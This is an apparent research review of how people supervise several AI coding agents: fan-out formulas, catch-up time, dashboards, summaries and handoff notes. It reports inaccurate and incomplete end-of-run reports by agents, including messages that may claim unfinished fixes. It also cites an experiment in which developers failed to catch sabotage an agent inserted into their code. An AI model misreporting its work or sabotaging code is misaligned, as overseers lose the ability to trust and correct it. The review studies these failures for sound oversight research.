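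In the first race, eight people competed for prizes by guiding up to 18 simulated robots through mazes to find ten targets. The simplest robots stopped at any obstacle, a second kind bounced off obstacles, and the most capable planned paths around the obstacles they could sense. The most capable robots stayed active 3.3 times as long as the simplest, and people kept 3.5 times as many of them moving. Interaction effort was about the same for all three kinds, as expected from the formula if the controls don't change.

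A later race varied only the robots' speed. With the bouncing robots, people kept 4.4 active at the slowest speed and 1.6 at the fastest, and each visit took about 39% more effort at the slowest speed. Olsen and Wood attribute the extra effort to watching more robots and switching between more contexts. With the simplest robots, effort was instead highest when people could barely keep one moving, so the race is only weak evidence that catching up takes longer with more robots.

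The same race shows why a high fan-out isn't a goal in itself. People kept more robots busy at the slowest speed because each robot took longer to reach an obstacle. Likewise, an agent that writes code at a third of the usual speed can be left alone for longer, so fan-out rises even though no more work gets done.

### Time an agent spends waiting

The simple formula assumes that the operator turns to each robot as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped this assumption and added the time a vehicle spends waiting:

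fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another that needed help at about the same time, a problem that *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models for software agents. It may also wait because the operator has lost situation awareness and hasn't noticed that it needs help. The vehicle also waits while the operator thinks during a visit, but Cummings and Mitchell count that as interaction time.

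Twelve people, nine of them pilots or trainee pilots, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. There were four groups of three. One had only a table of times, and the others had increasing amounts of help from the software, up to a version that armed and fired weapons on its own unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

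Operators took 81.5 seconds on average to deal with a drone after selecting it. Drones in a queue waited 35 seconds. When an operator did not notice a problem, the drone waited 264 seconds. Unnoticed problems caused 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one, counting the waits during visits.

Including the waits lowered the estimated limit for the busier session by 36% for the group with the most automation and by up to 67% for the others. Another group had software that predicted busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Its members became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. The percentages are rough because each group had only three people, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying specific results to other kinds of work.

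The experiment shows little about catching up. Cummings and Mitchell use the term "cognitive reorientation" for the time an operator needs to regain a correct picture of a drone's situation. They included this time in the 81.5 seconds but couldn't measure it separately, because the cursor movements and clicks their software recorded showed when an operator turned to a drone but not when the operator understood its problem. The fall in their estimates came mostly from unnoticed problems.

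Catching up holds up both the supervisor and the agent, whereas she can do something else while an agent waits unnoticed. Cummings and Mitchell counted a wait as lost awareness only when the operator was doing nothing else, so in their experiment the operator's time was lost as well. The developer, by contrast, spent most of the server agent's wait in a meeting.

Suppose each agent runs for 12 minutes, waits unnoticed for 4, and then needs 2 minutes of attention. The extended formula gives a fan-out of 3. But each agent takes only 2 of every 18 minutes of the supervisor's time, so she could supervise nine, with six working at any moment. If she noticed every agent immediately, she could still keep only six working, but each task would finish sooner. For a supervisor who has other things to do, the extended formula exaggerates how much unnoticed waiting reduces fan-out.

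### What a few minutes of catching up cost

The next example uses made-up numbers. Each agent can work alone for 12 minutes, and the supervisor needs 2 minutes to judge its work and write the next instruction, plus the resumption lag. Here the lag covers only catching up, so that no minute is counted twice. The seven-minute lag in the earlier timeline of the worksheet session also included judging and typing.

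| Resumption lag | Interaction time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 2 minutes | 7 |
| 1 minute | 3 minutes | 5 |
| 4 minutes | 6 minutes | 3 |

The first minute of catching up reduces the number of agents the supervisor can handle from seven to five, and the next three minutes together reduce it to three. She could try to make up for the lag by giving agents work that runs longer. To get back to seven agents, she would need runs of 18 minutes with a one-minute lag, or 36 minutes with a four-minute lag.

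Even these numbers are on the high side, because the formula assumes she works every minute. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. If she is busy only 70% of the time, the three fan-outs fall to 4.9, 3.5 and 2.1. A computer simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also suggests that robot operators may do better below their maximum capacity. Adding vehicles beyond a certain point can even reduce the total work done, and the capacity model that Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues (2013) describe in *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* includes such a decline.

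One of the developers Long and colleagues interviewed seems to have been close to full capacity. With five or six agents running, this person was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect". Most of the others typically ran three at once, as in the bottom row of the table, but they didn't necessarily need 4 minutes to catch up. Agents that run for 4 minutes and need 2 minutes of attention, with no lag, also give a fan-out of three.

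Twelve minutes is a long run by current standards. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, nine in ten runs were shorter than 6.4 minutes, and the median was 38 seconds. With 3 minutes of interaction, fan-out is about 3.1 for a 6.4-minute run and 1.2 for a 38-second run, so the median run leaves hardly any room for a second agent. Small requests probably also need shorter visits, which would raise that fan-out somewhat.

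Benchmark results can't replace measured neglect times. The research organisation METR reports the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. *Leverage Laws* (2026) points out that this measure leaves out the time people spend supervising. Even timing an agent by itself could mislead. Olsen and Wood first estimated neglect time by giving robots random goals and timing how long they kept going, but the estimates were much longer than the robots ran in actual use. People stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and gave it shorter goals when they didn't trust it.

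### When longer runs take longer to catch up on

The examples so far keep the lag the same however long the agent has been working, but Crandall and colleagues don't assume this. In their model, a robot's performance keeps falling after the operator turns to it until the operator understands its situation, and the whole visit may take longer after a longer absence. When they calculated how often a robot needs attention, they matched each length of absence with interaction times measured after absences of that length. It would therefore be a mistake to time a supervisor's visits after ten-minute runs and use the result to predict how many hour-long runs she can handle.

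Suppose that catching up takes half a minute plus a tenth of a minute for every minute away, and that judging and instructing still take 2 minutes. In a full rotation, the supervisor returns just as each agent's neglect time ends, so her time away equals the neglect time. Then

fan-out = neglect time / (2.5 + 0.1 × neglect time) + 1

with all times in minutes. These numbers are also illustrative. The last column of the table shows what happens if the lag stays at 1.7 minutes, its value after 12 minutes away.

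| Neglect time | Resumption lag | Fan-out with growing lag | Fan-out with lag fixed at 1.7 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 30 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 6.5 | 9.1 |
| 60 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.1 | 17.2 |
| 4 hours | 24.5 minutes | 10.1 | 65.9 |

Running agents for an hour instead of 12 minutes roughly quadruples fan-out if the lag is fixed, but doesn't quite double it if the lag grows with run length. With a growing lag, fan-out never exceeds 11, however long the runs become. Every ten minutes that an agent works adds a minute of catching up for the supervisor, so catching up on ten other agents would fill all her time. If she could judge and instruct instantly, hour-long runs would give a fan-out of about 10.2 instead of 8.1, but the limit would still be 11.

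If catch-up time grows in proportion to the work done, longer unattended runs help much less than the simple formula implies. The difference depends mainly on how fast catch-up time grows, which nobody has measured for software agents. At half the assumed rate, the ceiling is 21 agents, and at twice the rate it is 6.

A tenth of a minute of reading per minute of an agent's work is already a low rate for someone who reads carefully. Even allowing for the time that the agents in Zhu and colleagues' logs spent running tools, reading everything they wrote would take roughly two and a half to three and a half minutes per minute of work, which would leave no time for a second agent. A supervisor who spends a tenth of a minute reads only about 3 or 4% of what the agent writes. Some of the rest is reasoning that she couldn't read anyway, but she is trusting the agent on much of what she skips.

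Longer runs may also need longer instructions. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes orders in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the orders could take so much effort that the operator ends up with less free time than before. A supervisor who wants an agent to work for an hour without asking questions has to anticipate those questions, and the time she spends answering them in her request is also interaction time.

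### When catching up wouldn't grow

In Olsen and Wood's first race, interaction effort stayed about the same even though the most capable robots ran more than three times as long between commands. The fixed-lag column would be the better guide if the same were true of software agents, but their supervisors may have more to catch up on. A supervisor can see where a robot is in a maze by glancing at the map, and the route it took hardly matters for the next command. An hour of an agent's work can change many files and include decisions that later work depends on.

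Some agent tasks are more like the maze. If the developer asks for a faster PDF export and has a reliable test that compares the exported pages and times the run, she can check the result in a few seconds whether the agent worked for ten minutes or three hours. The same is true if the agent spends the extra time running tests, or trying approaches and discarding them, and leaves only a small change. In these cases, the time she needs to catch up depends on the size of the result, which needn't grow with the length of the run. A summary of fixed length could also keep that time from growing, if it was accurate and she could rely on it without reading the rest.

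Catch-up time could also grow more slowly than the length of the run. If the lag rises with the square root of the time away, and is again 1.7 minutes after 12 minutes, hour-long runs give a fan-out of about 12.6, and fan-out has no upper limit as runs get longer. This might happen if long and short runs require mostly the same knowledge, such as how the project is organised and what the request was for.

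The lag could also grow faster. An agent that misunderstands the request early on may build an hour's work on the mistake, and the supervisor then has to decide which parts to keep. If the lag rises with the square of the time away, starting from the same 1.7 minutes, fan-out peaks at about 4.5 with runs of 17 minutes and falls to 2.8 with runs of an hour. In that case, she could supervise more agents by interrupting them sooner.

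## Do summaries and dashboards help people return to an agent's work?

A fixed-length summary saves a supervisor time only if it is accurate and contains enough for her to choose the next instruction. Experiments suggest that summaries and dashboards help people keep track of several agents and find their place again more quickly. There is much less evidence that they help people notice when the work is wrong.

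### Reminders of a programmer's own work

*Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* (DeLine and Parnin, 2010) reports a survey of 371 programmers, conducted before coding agents existed. Programmers who put a task aside relied heavily on notes, which they kept in several media. The paper also describes a laboratory experiment that compared notes with two kinds of reminder that software compiled automatically from the programmer's activity. One showed the activity in chronological order as code snippets, and the other summarized all of it using program symbols such as method names.

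Programmers with either reminder succeeded twice as often as those with notes alone. The two reminders worked about equally well, but programmers strongly preferred the chronological snippets. The reminders differed in both order and form, so it's unclear whether programmers liked the timeline, the actual code or the combination. Preference is also an unreliable guide to usefulness, since people in the radar experiment kept using the unhelpful replay.

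These reminders recorded what the programmers themselves had done, so they could prompt their memory. A developer has no earlier thoughts to recall about code that an agent wrote while she was away. Similar reminders might still work for her own part of a session, such as her request, the files she opened and the corrections she typed.

### Sixteen developers with and without a dashboard

The closest test of this question with coding agents is Long and colleagues' experiment with ParallelPilot, a program that runs alongside a developer's existing tools. Its planning screen checks for tasks that would change the same file or that need another task's result, then proposes an order for the tasks and an agent for each. A logger records every session. The dashboard shows one card per task, in columns for finished, running and upcoming work.

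A language model monitors the logs. When an agent falls silent for a long time, hits an error or asks a question, its card blinks and shows a one-line explanation. When an agent reports that it has finished, the card asks the developer to check the result before she moves the task to the finished column. With this dashboard, the developer would probably have seen the question in the server session before she left for her meeting, if the agent had asked it by then. The dashboard would also have prompted her to check the worksheet, but she would still have had to find the fault in the PDF export herself.

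Sixteen developers each worked on two small projects, a dating app and a shopping app, with six tasks and 20 minutes per project. They used ParallelPilot for one project and only GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, for the other. Without ParallelPilot, they could still open several sessions, keep notes and ask Copilot for a plan. Half used ParallelPilot first, and the researchers varied which project went with which tool, so the effects of practice and of differences between the projects should mostly cancel out.

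The table gives the averages. The ratings run from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| People who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "Switching sessions disrupted my focus" | 4.50 | 2.69 |
| Noticing when agents had finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
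| Knowing what each agent was working on | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeding in redirecting an agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Participants completed 63% more tasks per minute with ParallelPilot and ran about one more agent at their busiest moment. They also found switching much less disruptive. But the differences in control and in redirecting agents were small enough to be chance. The improvement in knowing what each agent was doing is also uncertain, because it falls just short of significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Nine people saw no difference in how easy the agents' output was to verify, four found it easier with ParallelPilot, and three found it easier without.

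The gain in speed may not carry over to ordinary work. The researchers checked that completed tasks corresponded to real changes in the code, but nobody had to review the code or merge it into the main version, so the experiment would not have shown whether the extra tasks contained more faults. The experiment may also have understated the gain, because 14 people ran out of tasks when they used ParallelPilot.

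None of these figures measures resumption lag. The disruption rating records how switching felt to participants who knew which tool they were using and worked for the company that built it. They don't seem to have been flattering the tool, though, or they would probably have rated their control higher too. The short blocks may also understate the benefit, because a developer who comes back the next morning might get more out of a written record than these participants could. Dhanorkar and colleagues likewise caution that the developers they interviewed mostly gave agents small tasks, which made the work easier to review afterwards.

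### Three lengths of the same record

ParallelPilot keeps each session's history at three lengths. The full record is a timestamped log of the agent's actions, the developer's messages and the agent's replies. A medium-length document, which Long and colleagues call session memory, covers the context, decisions, progress and any points where the developer stepped in. A one-line update appears on the dashboard card. A small language model writes both shorter versions, so the developer doesn't have to interrupt the agent for a recap.

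The different lengths are useful at different points when the developer returns to an agent's work. She needs only the line on the card to decide which session to open. She can then read the session memory to recover what she asked for and what the agent decided, and check the full record where she doubts the memory. Because she reads the detail only when she wants it, catching up can take less time than reading everything.

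If a separate model writes the summary, she also doesn't have to rely entirely on the agent's description of itself. But that model's input includes the agent's messages, so if the worksheet agent writes that line breaks now work everywhere, the summary may just repeat the claim.

Participants rated the logs 5.09 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 6.63 for the planning screen and 6.88 for the dashboard. The logs are the part of ParallelPilot most directly meant for recovering context. They may have scored lower only because people rarely needed a history of work that had started ten minutes earlier, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that summaries are unhelpful.

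### Which part of the tool helped?

ParallelPilot changed many things at once, so the experiment can't show which of them made people faster. Better planning could have prevented agents from undoing each other's work. Each agent started with a prompt and a file of instructions that ParallelPilot prepared, so the agents may have worked better even if their supervisors didn't. The dashboard could have helped people notice waiting agents sooner, and the summaries could have helped them catch up faster. Any one of these changes could have raised the number of tasks per minute on its own.

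Participants whose ratings for planning and coordination improved most with ParallelPilot also tended to gain most in tasks per minute (a correlation of 0.62). Those whose ratings for monitoring improved most felt more efficient, but these ratings had no reliable link to gains in tasks per minute. This suggests that the planning screen made people faster, but the evidence is weak. The study had only 16 participants, and finishing all six tasks may have led people to rate the planning more favorably.

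There is another reason to suspect that planning explains part of ParallelPilot's benefit. Six of the eight people who used it first said they applied what they had learned when they then worked without it, especially by asking Copilot which tasks would touch the same files. If so, people can get part of the benefit without a dashboard. These participants' better planning would also have raised the scores for working without the tool, so the experiment may understate the difference between working with and without it.

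Fully separating the effects of the planning screen, the logger and the dashboard would take eight versions of the experiment, one for each combination of parts switched on or off. A simpler experiment on returning to an agent's work would give everyone the same plan and status lights, show the summaries to only half of them, and time each return. Other tools are also hard to test part by part. *An Interface for Observing and Steering Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) introduces AgentGUI, which combines pictures of what agents have done with manual and automatic steering of several long sessions, so a test of the whole program can't show the effect of the pictures alone.

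### Generated summaries against handwritten notes

*Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (Momeni and Hoeber, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of summaries. In the study, 36 computer science students searched the literature on security problems in internet routing, in two sittings a week apart. They all used the same search program, which grouped their saved sources by topic. Eighteen students wrote their own notes beneath each group. For the other 18, a language model wrote bullet points with references to the saved sources, and the students could correct these or have the program check them against the sources. In the first sitting, everyone had ten minutes to search and five to organise what they had found.

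A week later, the students with generated summaries took an average of 55 seconds from opening their work to making a new search, compared with 95 seconds for those with notes. The students with summaries also rated the program's support for resuming higher, at 4.17 out of 5 compared with 3.56. The two groups gave similar ratings for how well it had prepared them for the task, at 3.89 with summaries and 3.72 with notes.

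Saving forty seconds per visit matters to someone who makes many visits. In the earlier made-up example with 12-minute runs, cutting the resumption lag from 1 minute 35 seconds to 55 seconds raises the fan-out from about 4.3 to 5.1. But these times come from students returning to their own searches, and nobody knows whether a summary would save a supervisor more or less time.

Timing stopped at the first new search, whether or not that search was sensible, so a fluent summary might help people start again sooner without helping them understand more. The students' later work is somewhat reassuring, because 83% of the sources saved by the summary group were relevant, compared with 74% in the notes group. When all the students wrote down what they had learned at the end, the summary group described more concepts correctly (10.6 on average, compared with 8.1), but the notes group explained more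 connections between concepts (4.5, compared with 2.7). Students who had written notes also became more certain of what they knew.

Both kinds of knowledge matter to a supervisor. A list of an agent's actions is enough for her to see that it changed the preview. To suspect that the change might also break the PDF, she has to know how the preview and the PDF are connected, and writing seems to have helped the students more with that kind of knowledge.

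Students also had to correct the summaries, fixing an average of 1.2 factual errors each in the first sitting and 2.1 in the second. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote the summaries, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. Students could check each bullet point against its source, which is easier than checking a sentence about an agent's work against changes in a dozen files.

The comparison wasn't entirely fair to handwritten notes, because five minutes is a short time to write them and the generated summaries appeared at once. The summaries also came with references and a checking function, so this comparison also tested several features together. The students had picked every source that the model summarised, whereas a supervisor picks the task and the agent chooses most of what happens next. A summary of the agent's work therefore contains much more that is new to her.

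### What agents leave out of their own reports

A supervisor usually has a summary already, because coding agents tend to end a run with a message about what they did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with logs of the agents' actions in 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, the collection from open-source developers. More than four-fifths of the sessions came from Claude Code. The messages referred to about one in eleven of the agents' actions. A language model that was given only the message and asked to list the kinds of action the agent had taken recovered roughly a fifth of the log.

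This is less alarming than it sounds, because most developers don't want to hear about every file an agent opened or every command it repeated. The researchers also matched each statement in a message to at most one action, so "I updated the spacing in all 12 files" would count as reporting one edit and omitting 11. The study didn't measure how well people understood the work after reading the messages.

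More worryingly, messages were equally incomplete whether or not the developer later had to correct the agent. A supervisor therefore can't tell from how complete a message is whether the agent's work will need correcting.

The closing messages also became more like the agent's original plan when the agent departed from it. The researchers reduced each plan, log and message to a sequence of broad action types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and checked which sequences matched better. In general the messages did not resemble the plan more than the log, but the further the work moved from the plan, the more they resembled the plan rather than the log. This comparison is too rough to prove that any particular message was false. But it suggests that in the worksheet job, an agent that planned to fix the preview and then the PDF, and stopped after the preview, might still describe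 both fixes.

Asking another language model to check an agent's message may not help much. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether the log supported agents' statements, then judged 99 of the harder cases by hand. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 statements that the human check rejected, so the researchers drew no conclusion about how often agents make false statements. A stronger model might do better than the small one they used, but a dashboard that marks messages as verified after such a check could make things worse.

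Some coding tools also let the agent keep a task list, which agents did in 1,211 of these sessions. Agents typically write the list early and divide the work much as the user's request does, so the list is a good place to look for work that never happened. If the developer's list had separate lines for the preview and the PDF, an unticked PDF line would remind her that the PDF was missing. Since the agent ticks off its own list, a ticked line is no better evidence that the work was done than the agent's closing message.

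Long and colleagues' interviewees relied on small signs of activity, such as the moving Claude logo or Copilot's blinking dot. These show when an agent has stopped, but not whether it has finished, failed or asked a question.

### People check without finding the fault

A complete record of an agent's work is of little use if people don't read it. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, titled after a remark by one of the participants, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use Cline, a coding agent, to write a script that copied data between Excel files. The engineers thought hard about the request and the agent's plan, but their attention dropped once the agent started working and text filled the screen. Two of them looked around the room until the agent produced a result.

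Afterwards, none of the four engineers could correctly state how many functions the script had, and only two understood what the first function did. This is more an illustration than a measurement, because there were only four people and no comparison group, and a supervisor can manage well without knowing the number of functions. But these engineers had stayed with a single agent on a small task, and someone who spends that time on another agent's work will probably remember even less.

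Better displays might make checking an agent's work quicker. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined this in three studies of 12 people each. The studies used Magentic-UI, a program whose agent carries out tasks in a web browser. It shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

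In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They wanted to leave the agent working and return later, but found the record wordy and repetitive. One said that after missing something, "it's hard for me to go back". Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical trouble, participants and the agent together got the pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts, a list of tuna recipes wrong in five of ten, and the savings on aquarium tickets wrong in ten of twelve. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but only two were there.

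Next, the researchers asked people whether the agent's answers to finished tasks were right. They tried a flowchart of the agent's process, a version built around citations, and a version built around the task's specification. People found the fewest errors with the flowchart and the most with the specification. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about it in a reasonable way, so a tidy picture of the process can make a bad result more convincing. Leaving the process out didn't work well either, because people felt lost.

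The final interface showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their overall accuracy barely changed. Those who missed an error with it were more confident that the agent was right than those who missed one with the ordinary display. Twelve participants are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence was the largest of the three effects.

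A summary that lists the requirements is close to what the developer needs. If the worksheet summary began with "line breaks in the preview" and "line breaks in the PDF", she would have two things to look for, whereas a history of the agent's steps would give her none. The list has to stay current, though, because participants in these studies often changed their minds about what counted as correct while the agent was working.

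People who actively check an agent's work can still check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected agents' output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, one that causes no visible failure. Sometimes they misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although they were much better at finding defects in some than in others. The developer could make the same mistake by running all the worksheet agent's tests, seeing them pass and never opening a PDF. If a dashboard showed a green light for "tests passed", she would be more likely to stop there.

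Alerts can fail too. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% didn't detect sabotage that an agent had put into their code. Even when a monitoring program warned them explicitly, 56% accepted the malicious code, saying they "didn't dwell on" the alerts. A blinking card may work better for a question, which the supervisor can simply answer, than for a suspected fault, which she has to investigate.

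### Does rebuilding the context by hand keep understanding alive?

Some developers who tried ParallelPilot thought it made them understand less. Two said that in their usual way of working, they had to work out again what the agent was doing and how far it had got each time they returned to a session, and that this fixed the work in their memory. Another described using the dashboard as "giving up my internal representation". One of the two who didn't prefer ParallelPilot worried about losing control and reported "not thinking as hard".

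The theory of memory for goals partly supports this objection, since a supervisor who has to recall her request at every visit should remember it better than one who reads it on a card. The students who wrote their own notes also made more connections between ideas. A supervisor who knows less about the code is less able to correct an agent, which might explain why participants noticed problems sooner with ParallelPilot but felt no better able to redirect the agents.

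Long and colleagues reply that some of the effort was never useful. Hunting through windows for the right session teaches a developer nothing about the code. They argue that designers should remove that effort and make it easy to go from a summary to the code, decisions and other evidence behind it, a step they call "re-engagement". They also suggest choosing the level of detail for each task. For example, a change to a database's structure deserves a closer look than a corrected typo.

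ParallelPilot already let people go straight to an agent's work, since clicking a card opened the agent's terminal or session memory. People's sense of control didn't reliably improve, and one participant described "a tendency to just keep going forward" without inspecting the work closely. Making the work easy to reach evidently doesn't ensure that people inspect it. However, the experiment gave them little reason to do so, because it rewarded finished tasks and didn't require them to review any code.

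The objection that rebuilding context by hand protects understanding also lacks good evidence. If it were true, people should have felt more in control without ParallelPilot, and they didn't. But nobody tested what they knew about the code with or without the tool, so both sides rely on people's own impressions. A fairer test would have developers supervise several agents with or without summaries, then take the summaries away, plant a fault in one session, and see who could find it and explain how to fix it. If those who had worked without summaries did better, that would suggest that rebuilding context had helped them understand the code.

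A supervisor who pieces together an agent's work by hand on every visit will understand it better but have time to supervise fewer agents. This may be the right choice for a risky change and a waste of time for a routine one.

A dashboard may also be able to keep some of the benefit simply by asking the supervisor what she expects before it opens the summary. The developer would type "line breaks in the preview and the PDF", and could then notice that the summary mentions only the preview. Catalan and colleagues recommend designs that make people think before they see an AI system's answer. They cite a usability-testing experiment in which people who saw the system's suggestions only after analysing a recording themselves thought the work more efficient and trusted the suggestions more. That doesn't prove that their judgments were better.

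## What should a handoff note say, and what do such notes leave out?

A handoff note is a short written record of a task's goal, state and next step for whoever takes the task up next. A particular risk is that the note is accurate but leaves out the one fact its reader needs. The best evidence on such notes comes from hospitals, where doctors hand over patients at every change of shift and researchers can count the mistakes that follow. Two studies from 2026 examine notes that agents wrote for other agents. No published study seems to have tested which handoff notes help a person return to an agent's work.

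### Shift changes in hospitals

A doctor starting a night shift takes over patients she may never have met, whose condition can change before morning. I-PASS is a format for handing over these patients, both aloud and in writing. Its letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. The illness severity shows which patients she should watch most closely, the action list gives what to do for each, and the contingency plans cover how to respond if something goes wrong. In the synthesis, she repeats the main points so that the departing doctor can correct her.

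In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) tested the I-PASS handoff format on children's wards at nine hospitals. Each hospital counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, and counted again for six more. Junior doctors attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role play, and senior doctors watched real handoffs and gave feedback. Research nurses searched patients' records for possible errors. Two doctors who didn't know which period an incident came from then judged whether it was an error and whether it had harmed the patient.

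Over 10,740 admissions, errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Nonpreventable harm stayed about the same, at 3.0 and 2.8, which makes it less likely that the nurses recorded fewer problems the second time. Spoken handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the improvement. Handoffs became more complete at all nine hospitals, but errors fell reliably at only six. The hospitals also introduced the format together with the training and feedback, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the format.

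Later studies mostly point the same way. *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions* (McCarthy, Motala and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten years of research and found moderately certain evidence that I-PASS reduces errors and harm. Ten of its 13 studies concerned I-PASS, a variant or a precursor. Errors fell by nearly half in the precursor study, but that study covered a single hospital, so the smaller effect at nine hospitals is probably a better guide to what other hospitals can expect. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (2022) covers 32 hospitals, where the rate of harm linked to handoffs fell from 1.7 to 0.9 events per person-year. These rates come from a survey that 59% of the doctors answered, which is weaker evidence than a search of patients' records.

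Better notes don't always lead to better results. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that surgical handoffs were still more complete 18 months after the programme began, but readmissions did not fall reliably. PSNet's summary of pooled studies, *Meta-analyses of the effects of standardized handoff protocols* (2017), reports that structured handoffs pass on more information but can take longer and can still leave things out.

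### When one agent takes over from another

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent and gave its unfinished files to a successor agent. They used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects with tests that check whether a solution works. They stopped the original agent at three points, which were after its first edit to the program, after its first test result following an edit, and after its first edit following a failed test. All 75 runs reached the first two points and 31 reached the third, for a total of 181 interruptions.

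Every successor received the original task description and the same files. Some received nothing else. Others also got the raw trace (the full log of the original agent's work), a free-form summary of it, or structured notes with fixed headings. Software filled in some headings from the log, such as the changed files, the latest test command and its result. A language model filled in the rest, including what the agent had done, what remained uncertain, what someone might need to undo and what to do next.

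The original agent ran on Qwen, an openly available language model, and the successors ran on Qwen, Gemma or Devstral. The table gives the share of tasks solved, calculated from the published results as an average over the three successors. An event is one action by the agent or one response from a tool.

| What the successor received | Solved, interrupted after first edit | Solved, after first test result | Solved, after first edit following a failed test | Median events (Qwen / Gemma / Devstral) | Length of opening prompt |
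|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 43% | 43% | 31% | 99 / 49 / 175 | 7,200 characters |
| Files and raw trace | 49% | 54% | 44% | 41 / 21 / 73 | 87,000 characters |
| Files and summary | 48% | 48% | 39% | 53 / 33 / 123 | 9,800 characters |
| Files and structured notes | 44% | 52% | 40% | 55 / 39 / 125 | 10,000 characters |

Successors with only the files had the most trouble after a failed test, because the files don't show which test the original agent ran or why it made its last edit. Successors with the raw trace needed 57 to 59% fewer events than those with only the files, and successors with either kind of note needed 20 to 46% fewer. The raw trace made the opening prompt about 12 times as long, but the models still processed less text in total because successors took fewer steps. These savings don't account for the work of writing the notes.

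The gains in solved tasks were smaller. The raw trace helped all three successors, but the gains from notes were reliable only for Devstral. The solved rates include 61 interruptions where the original agent had already finished the job, so the successor only had to avoid breaking it. Devstral left the code working in 77% of these cases with the files alone and in 98% with a summary. At the 110 interruptions where the job was unfinished, the three successors together completed 18% with the files alone, 20% with a summary, 21% with structured notes and 25% with the raw trace. The notes were therefore better at saving effort and protecting finished work than at helping successors complete unfinished work.

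KC and Budathoki also read individual runs to see what went wrong. Some short notes told the general story but left out the exact test command or a warning that mattered for the next edit. Some successors trusted the original agent's interpretation too much and carried on in the wrong direction. In one task, only the successor with structured notes succeeded. Its notes named the bug, the relevant test and a doubt about the partial fix. In another, the structured notes left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor that received them failed, while those with a summary or the raw trace succeeded.

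### The count that nobody wrote down

An agent may also need to leave itself a note. *The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) describes a shared table of tasks through which agents at the company Corvic hand each other work. When an agent has to wait for something, it leaves a note in the table and stops. Later it can resume from the note without rereading everything it has done.

To test this, Hunt and colleagues simulated an agent that migrated 10, 50 or 200 data tables one at a time. Partway through, the agent discovered a setting that it had to keep using. It then started a job that would take hours, and stopped. When it resumed, it had to state the job's identifier, the number of tables migrated, the next table and the setting. The same small language model played the agent throughout, with 20 runs for each combination.

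| What the agent resumed from | Successful runs of 20, with 10 tables | With 50 tables | With 200 tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its full history | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| A note, with the contents left to the agent | 20 | 15 | 1 |
| A note written from a checklist | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| "Waiting for the migration job to finish" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the notes in the second row, the researchers told the agent only to write for a reader who couldn't see its conversation. With 200 tables, 19 runs failed. In 17 of them, the agent gave the right identifier, next table and setting but had no count of the tables it had migrated. It could have counted them while it still had its history, but it never wrote the number down and couldn't work it out from the note alone. Hunt and colleagues didn't investigate why this happened more often in longer jobs. With ten tables, the agent may have listed them all in the note.

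The agent succeeded every time when given the checklist, which named the four facts it would need. This is a fair test of whether an agent can follow a checklist, but the researchers could write a perfect one only because they had also written the questions. In ordinary work, nobody can list in advance everything that someone returning to a task will want to know.

A note also didn't reduce total token use when the agent resumed only once. With 200 tables, the agent that resumed from a checklist note read 639 tokens, compared with 8,308 for its full history. Including the tokens used to write the note, however, the total was 10,978 with the note and 9,401 with the history. The note would reduce the total only if the agent resumed several times.

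### What a supervisor needs from a note

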